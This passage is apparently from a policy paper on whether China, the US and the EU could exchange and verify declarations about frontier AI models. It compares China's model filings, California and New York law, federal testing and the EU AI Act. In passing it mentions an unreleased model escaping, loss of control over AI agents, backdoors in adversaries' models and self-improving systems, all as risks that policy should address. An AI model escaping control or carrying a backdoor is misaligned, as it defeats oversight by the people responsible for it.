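| Industry ministry | Licenses commercial data centres and compiles China's chemical declarations | Control of the AI filing system |
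| China AI Safety and Development Association | Brings together research institutions and represents them in international discussions | Legal power to demand information or commit the state |

If a declaration covered only filed services, the CAC would be the natural choice to compile it and the foreign ministry to send it. If it also covered computing, the industry ministry would have to contribute. That ministry licenses companies that sell data centre services, but a developer that builds a data centre only for itself does not need that licence.

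The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in 2025, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It would be well suited to comparing test methods with foreign researchers. But if it published a list of Chinese models, the list would have only the authority of the experts who compiled it, so other states could not treat an omission as a breach by the Chinese government.

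The official talks have involved several of these bodies. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists the CAC and the industry ministry among the supporting agencies, apparently at the 2024 dialogue. American and Chinese officials also discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The commerce ministry therefore has a claim to be involved too, especially now that it registers exports of AI technology.

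Without a coordinating body like the one for chemical declarations, the CAC could truthfully confirm that its own list was complete while another ministry knew of a model that was not on it.

### What China agreed to in 2026

After President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI between their governments, the first since May 2024. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that the announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors", such as terrorist groups. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, but Beijing did not confirm that timetable.

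In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based there. Its main aim is to help developing countries close the "intelligence gap", as Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* translates the term. *Can China's Artificial Intelligence governance experience travel?*, from the Pakistani news agency APP, reports that alongside the signing China promised 5,000 training places over five years and a set of regional cooperation centres. China's commerce ministry has since promised to make it easier to export AI technology that WAICO members need for training, sharing technology and writing common rules.

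These accounts describe sharing technology and regulatory experience but do not mention declarations or verification. WAICO could in principle collect members' reports on their AI systems, but it would be an awkward verifier because it would be based in Shanghai and China would have far more to declare than most members.

The conference where countries signed the agreement did offer one small precedent for outside checks. APP reports that the Swiss company SGS had audited Huawei's management of AI across nearly 100 sites worldwide and certified it under an international standard. The audit was voluntary and did not cover what any model can do. Still, a foreign auditor examined one of China's most sensitive technology companies, and Huawei presented the result as an achievement.

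Xi's visit to Washington in September produced more specific commitments. The two governments established a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. As Stan points out, its fact sheet does not define an incident. By mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

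The incident channel comes closest to sharing the information in Chinese filings. If a Chinese model attacked an American computer system, Beijing could include the model's filing number in its warning, and the CAC could use the number to find the developer and the last official test results. Nobody appears to have proposed this. The approach would fail in some of the most worrying cases, such as an escape by an unreleased model that had no filing number.

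On 10 November, Bessent said that the United States expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would bring the talks closer to the work of the CAC, which already tests models before release. But sharing methods is a much smaller step than sharing results. Chinese officials could explain how they choose test questions without revealing how any company's model answered them.

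Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for more "communication and coordination" on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for relations in general. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI, but the Chinese account does not mention that agreement.

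| Agreement or meeting | Sharing information | Declarations | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue announced in May | No details | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| WAICO, July | Technology, training and regulatory experience | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September | Views on risks, and communication about incidents | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Shenzhen meeting, November | General communication on AI risks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

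It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and the leaders discussed AI there. Neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention a session between technical officials. The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange, held a meeting without announcing it, or missed their deadline. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

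### The case that Beijing would not act in good faith

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, thinks Beijing would use safety talks mainly to catch up with the United States. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit, he accepts that both countries would suffer if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon. But he argues that China's leaders worry more about falling behind in AI than about such misuse.

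His main evidence is the dialogue of May 2024. The United States sent technical experts to discuss the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats, who complained about export controls on chips. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also describes the two delegations as mismatched. A former American official gave a similar account of the preparations in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, recalling that Beijing at first had little interest in discussing AI and changed its mind partly because it saw little downside.

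McGuire also writes that Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and that some think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Within nine months of that crisis, Washington and Moscow had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

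He concludes from this that China would be very unlikely to accept real limits on its AI, that nobody could verify an agreement, and that China would probably break it. He recommends narrow safety talks combined with much tighter export controls, which he thinks could extend the American lead from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. China would then have more reason to want limits on American AI and to fear being caught cheating.

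The 2024 talks are good evidence of what China wanted then, but they were a single meeting, and China has since joined AI talks at several levels. McGuire's view of arms control is also too sweeping to apply to declarations. China has allowed hundreds of chemical inspections, although it stopped publishing its plutonium figures when it had no obligation to continue. Its record suggests that a binding duty and a right of inspection matter more than statements of goodwill.

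McGuire's claim that verification is impossible goes further than the research supports. Outsiders would struggle to find a small secret project, but they could check many declared models and large data centres. He also predicted that nuclear weapons would be the only military field in which both countries agreed to limit AI. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting seems to contradict this, but no method of verifying the agreement he described has been published, and the agreement may require very little of either side.

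McGuire's proposed remedy would also make a useful declaration harder to obtain, because the more Washington restricts chips, the more Beijing has to lose by declaring where they are. He might reply that China would refuse to declare them anyway until it had more to gain from an agreement.

### The case for narrow exchanges

Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, shares much of this scepticism. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he describes the 2024 talks in nearly the same way and rejects any deal in which Washington would supply chips in return for safety promises. But he believes conditions have changed. Chinese institutions have invested more in safety, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has run tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the tests' results resembled his own company's.

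Singer therefore wants the two governments to start by comparing how they test models. They could discuss how to organise a *red team*, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. He does not want them to share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could increase the danger. Developers would advise the American side on what it could safely disclose.

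Several Chinese experts have proposed similar exchanges. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggested technical exchanges on testing, a shared vocabulary, exercises based on imagined incidents and a way to communicate about real ones. AI Safety in China reports her concern that one country could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. In September, Xiao (2026) argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. On this view, the two sides do not need to trust each other first, because both would gain from preventing such a mistake.

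Her colleague Sun Chenghao would add detailed rules to the 2024 agreement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons and invite other nuclear powers to join it. Sun also wants the two countries to assess risks that cross borders, including loss of control over AI agents and misuse by terrorists.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set out conditions that are more directly relevant to filings. She supports exchanges on incident reports and model-testing methods, as long as they stay within a few high-risk areas, and wants developing countries to have a say. But she wrote that China would not accept a passive role in risk assessments or compliance systems that the United States had designed alone. A demand for the CAC's files on American terms would be an example.

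These experts do not speak for the government, and none of the proposals reported here involves handing over filings. But their support for testing exchanges is more informative than general statements about cooperation, because it identifies something each side could offer. Samm Sacks of the American think tank New America likewise told Reuters, in an article republished by ThePrint, that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important start.

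McGuire and Singer both want talks to be limited to safety and to exclude chips, but they disagree about whether such talks can achieve much before the balance of power changes. Singer is probably right about exchanges of testing methods, which require little trust and can be stopped by either side at any time. McGuire's doubts are more persuasive for a full declaration of models and computing, because China would give up valuable information at once and then have to rely on the other side's later behaviour.

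The filings offer some intermediate steps, though nobody appears to have proposed them as a sequence. China could first explain how the CAC tests models and answer questions about services already on its public list. It could then tell the other side when a developer filed a model above an agreed level of training compute, without revealing the file. A refusal to answer even simple questions about public entries would support McGuire's view, and no one would have lost much by asking. If China did answer, the other side would soon have to provide the same information about its own models to meet Cai's demand for reciprocity.

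## What could the United States and the European Union declare in return?

Beijing would expect something in return for any declaration it made. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has ruled out a passive role for China in compliance systems that the United States designs alone. In *AI Safety*, a set of comments by fellows of the think tank CEPA, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) expected little from the September summit in Washington, and Lewis thought Xi mainly wanted to reassert China's status as a peer of the United States. A Chinese declaration with no American counterpart would undermine that status.

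The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires most of its members to accept full safeguards but exempts a few, including China. This precedent for unequal treatment is therefore unlikely to persuade China to accept one-sided inspection of its AI.

### What counts as an equal exchange

Swapping existing files would work badly because each government could complain that it had given more than it received. China would hand over records of how well its chatbots avoid banned political content, which the United States doesn't need. American companies would hand over their plans for preventing catastrophes, a subject that Chinese filings barely cover.

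It would be better to agree on a list of questions first and let each government answer them from whatever records it has or can obtain. The same questions can still burden one side more than the other, depending largely on the compute threshold. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in American state laws, the United States would probably have to declare many more models than China, whose developers have fewer advanced chips. At 10²⁴ FLOP, China would have to declare models like DeepSeek-V3, while American states require no reports on models of that size.

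Open models complicate the bargain further. American officials can download and test many of China's best models without permission. The web page of NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the federal government's AI testing centre, lists an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. Chinese officials cannot download the leading closed American models, so Beijing could ask for test results on them in return for access that Washington already has. Washington could reply that American developers publish safety reports that Beijing can read.

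### California and New York

Most of the binding duties in the United States come from state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties.

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage *catastrophic risk*. The codified text on the legal database Counsel Stack defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage.

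Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before it deploys a new model. The report must include the model's intended uses, restrictions, and input and output types, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and any outside evaluators' role in them. A company can redact its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

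California also collects some information about models that the public cannot use. According to the law firm O'Melveny, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These summaries need not reveal how many unreleased models a company has or how much compute it used to train them. The California Legislature exempted the summaries and companies' incident reports from the state's public records law. China has no equivalent because it exempts internal models from filing altogether.

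New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The deadline for reporting a serious incident is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A report must contain the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

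New York also has the nearest American equivalent to an entry in China's algorithm registry. Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, it must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement gives the company's identity, contact details and, if it is closely held, its owners. It can come earlier than a Chinese filing, but it identifies the company, not the model.

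A US state could not send its files to Beijing as an American declaration, because the Constitution forbids states to make agreements with foreign powers unless Congress consents. California's law lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government, and from 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of incidents without naming companies. Washington could forward each summary to Beijing, though China could also download it because it will be public.

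### Federal testing

The US government once planned to collect the information a verifier would most want. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies with very large computing clusters were to report their locations and total computing power. The department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished it, and President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. No current federal rule appears to require these reports.

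Federal testing now depends largely on voluntary agreements with developers. CAISSI, known until recently as CAISI and part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, signs these agreements and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for publishing the tests.

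These tests cover dangers that the CAC's standard omits, so their results would be among the most useful things Washington could offer. But CAISI would be an awkward partner for Beijing. Its mandate includes looking for backdoors in adversaries' models and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Its independence is also in doubt at home. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a White House office recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. China could object that the US government was vouching for its own companies, as sceptics say of the CAC.

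A second channel is more secretive. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order provides for confidentiality and intellectual property protection, and does not authorise mandatory licensing.

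The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) found that many details were still confidential. The framework remained unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The United States cannot include a classified score in a declaration without declassifying it. Even a list of covered models would reveal to Beijing which American systems were best at hacking.

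The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and judge the models. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. That might reassure Americans, but Chinese officials would probably see little difference between the NSA and a laboratory that works under contract to the Pentagon.

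The US government's power over models goes beyond these voluntary schemes. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government can evidently act against a model it already knows about, even though no federal rule requires developers to report their models routinely.

### Bills in Congress

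The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. Like the state laws, it sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the bill's duties for three tiers of company.

| Tier | Size over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
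| Frontier developer | Any | Publish transparency reports and report critical incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also register, publish a framework, undergo a yearly audit and report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed verification organisation with access to unredacted records at any time |

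A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the registrations and incident reports. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. Renewal would require new findings. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own requirements on the same subjects.

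The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would help an exchange with China mainly by giving one federal office the information that companies would otherwise send to separate state offices. The licensed organisations could also check what companies told that office. But the public registry would list developers, not models, and the bill's summary mentions no duty to report a model's exact training compute. The bill would also let the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less compute, some of those models will fall outside the law.

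LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows the bill still in committee. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce it. The same applies to the House bill on reporting dangerous capabilities, described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), senators have been negotiating a separate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws. An American declaration in December 2026 would therefore have to rely on state files, voluntary tests and whatever companies had published.

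### The European Union

The EU is the only one of the three that clearly collects figures on training compute. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it has similar capabilities or impact.

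The notification can therefore arrive while training is still under way. The imaginary company with 50,000 chips, which needed about 58 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on the sixth day. Its notification would be due by about the twentieth day, more than five weeks before the run reached 10²⁶ FLOP. Providers of large models normally know their plans well before training starts, which should bring the deadline forward.

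Providers must also keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office, covering the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, training time, compute and energy use. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 describe two ways of estimating compute, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture. The same two methods gave matching figures for V3.

The provider of a model with systemic risk must also protect it against theft, report serious incidents and test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. A voluntary code of practice, also from July 2025, explains how to comply. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, and first reports of serious incidents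 are due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the first signatories. Meta refused to sign, and the first published list included no Chinese developer.

The code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are binding. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU. It excludes military and national security systems and, generally, models that a company uses only for its own research.

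Article 78 of the Act already lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators where necessary, under arrangements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. Neither the Chinese filing rules nor the American state laws have such an explicit provision. But much of the Commission's information on the most capable models concerns American companies. If the Commission gave the Chinese government the compute figures for an OpenAI model, the US government would surely object, and companies might share less with the AI Office in future.

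The EU could instead help check declarations without handing over files. Suppose a Chinese company offered a model above 10²⁵ FLOP in both China and Europe. Beijing would declare a range for the model's training compute, and the Commission would say only whether the figure the company had reported to it fell within that range. An American model could go through the same check. Nobody appears to have proposed this, and it would need a legal arrangement first. The check would show only whether the company had given both authorities consistent figures.

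### The three systems compared

The table splits the American channels into two because the states can compel companies to report and the federal testing schemes cannot.

| | China's model filing | California and New York | US federal testing | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Offering a built or adapted generative model to the mainland public | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | Company chooses to take part | General-purpose model for the EU market, above 10²⁵ FLOP |
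| Compute | No known requirement to report it | Sets who is covered, but no exact figure required | No public requirement | Reported to the Commission |
| Dangerous-capability tests | None required | Large developers assess risks and publish summaries | Cyber, biological and chemical tests | Required |
| Internal use | Exempt | Large developers report risks to California | Access before release is possible | Mostly outside the rules |
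| What is public | Short lists of services | Frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions | Some assessments; the cyber threshold is classified | Summary of training data and a list of models with systemic risk |
| Who can compel | CAC | State authorities | Nobody, under the voluntary agreements | European Commission |

The thresholds matter as much as the duties. The next table applies them to five models. The third and fourth are imaginary.

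| Model | China | EU systemic-risk duties | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lychee Chat's adapted model, offered in China | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| DeepSeek-V3, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Covered if offered to the Chinese public | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| Model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sold worldwide | Covered | Covered | Below the threshold |
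| American model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, not offered in China | Not covered | Covered if offered in the EU | Covered |
| The same American model, used only by its developer | Not covered | Mostly not covered | Partly covered |

Only the third of the five models appears in both Chinese and European records, and none is certain to appear in all three governments' records. The governments would need a common threshold before they could compare their lists, and each would then have to ask companies about some models that its current rules don't cover.

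Four fields need no new law on any side: the developer's name, a contact for official questions, the name of the model or service, and its intended use. The governments could add the release date if they agreed whether it meant first public access or official approval. An exchange with only these fields would work as a directory of models and their developers. If a named Chinese model disrupted an American hospital, officials could find its developer quickly, which would help the new incident channel between the two governments.

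Different governments lack different pieces of the more useful information. The EU has compute figures, while American states know only that a covered model exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. American and European authorities require or carry out dangerous-capability tests, which the CAC does not require. In one possible trade, Washington would start collecting compute figures and Beijing would add tests for cyberattack and weapons capabilities. Both governments would have to change their rules, so neither could call the deal a surrender to the other's system. Nobody appears to have proposed this trade.

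Military systems would be easier to leave out fairly, at least formally. The Chinese and European rules exclude them, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A first exchange could also exclude military systems without requiring one side to reveal more than the other. But the exclusion would give more benefit to the government with the larger secret programme, and neither side could easily tell which government that was.

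### American resistance

On 19 November in Shenzhen, Trump told Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026) quotes his promise to block any "globalist regulation". He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements.

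This makes a treaty with a new inspection agency very unlikely while Trump is president. It is less of an obstacle to a bilateral exchange of facts, which would not restrict what companies could build. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, which EconoTimes also reports, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". An American official who wanted an exchange would do well to present it as easily obtained intelligence about Chinese AI and to leave the word "regulation" out of the text.

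Fear of losing trade secrets may be harder to overcome. Kevin Allison, one of the CEPA fellows, points to *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accuses Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property by distilling American models. A Chinese verifier with an unrestricted test account would be collecting the answers that distillation requires. Washington would therefore be much more willing to declare scores and ranges than to let Chinese officials question a closed model at length. China could refuse such access to its own closed models for the same reason, which would make both countries' declarations harder to check.

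Allison also doubts that the two governments mean the same thing by risk, because he thinks Beijing cares most about protecting the Party. Elly Rostoum, another fellow, thinks neither side has much interest in cooperating on cybersecurity and considers the hacking agreement of the mid-2010s largely dead. That counts against starting with cyberattack, even though both countries can measure it. Their colleague Emily Otto sees more common ground in keeping control of AI, because either country would want to stop a system that was improving itself in a dangerous direction. In Lewis and colleagues, she recommends that the United States lead by example and forbid its laboratories from fully automating their research. A declaration on that subject would have to cover internal use, which Chinese filings do not yet cover.

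### American support

Some of the companies that would have to report are asking for federal rules. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for turning recent and pending state laws into a federal framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) calls this approach "reverse federalism". A federal framework of this kind would give the US government a single set of records to draw on, and developers would already have prepared for most of the duties.

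Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed legislation that would require frontier laboratories to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause and has warned that Chinese dominance in AI would threaten national security, so his support for domestic rules is not an offer to share Anthropic's files with the Chinese government.

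Amodei's proposals would nevertheless supply much of what an American declaration now lacks. Mandatory assessments would cover companies that currently decline voluntary tests. Evaluators inside a laboratory could confirm how the laboratory was using an unreleased model, which outsiders cannot see from a transparency report. Amodei also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build its successor. If China adopted the same interval, each government could declare such a model at the start of the wait, giving the other two or three months to ask questions.
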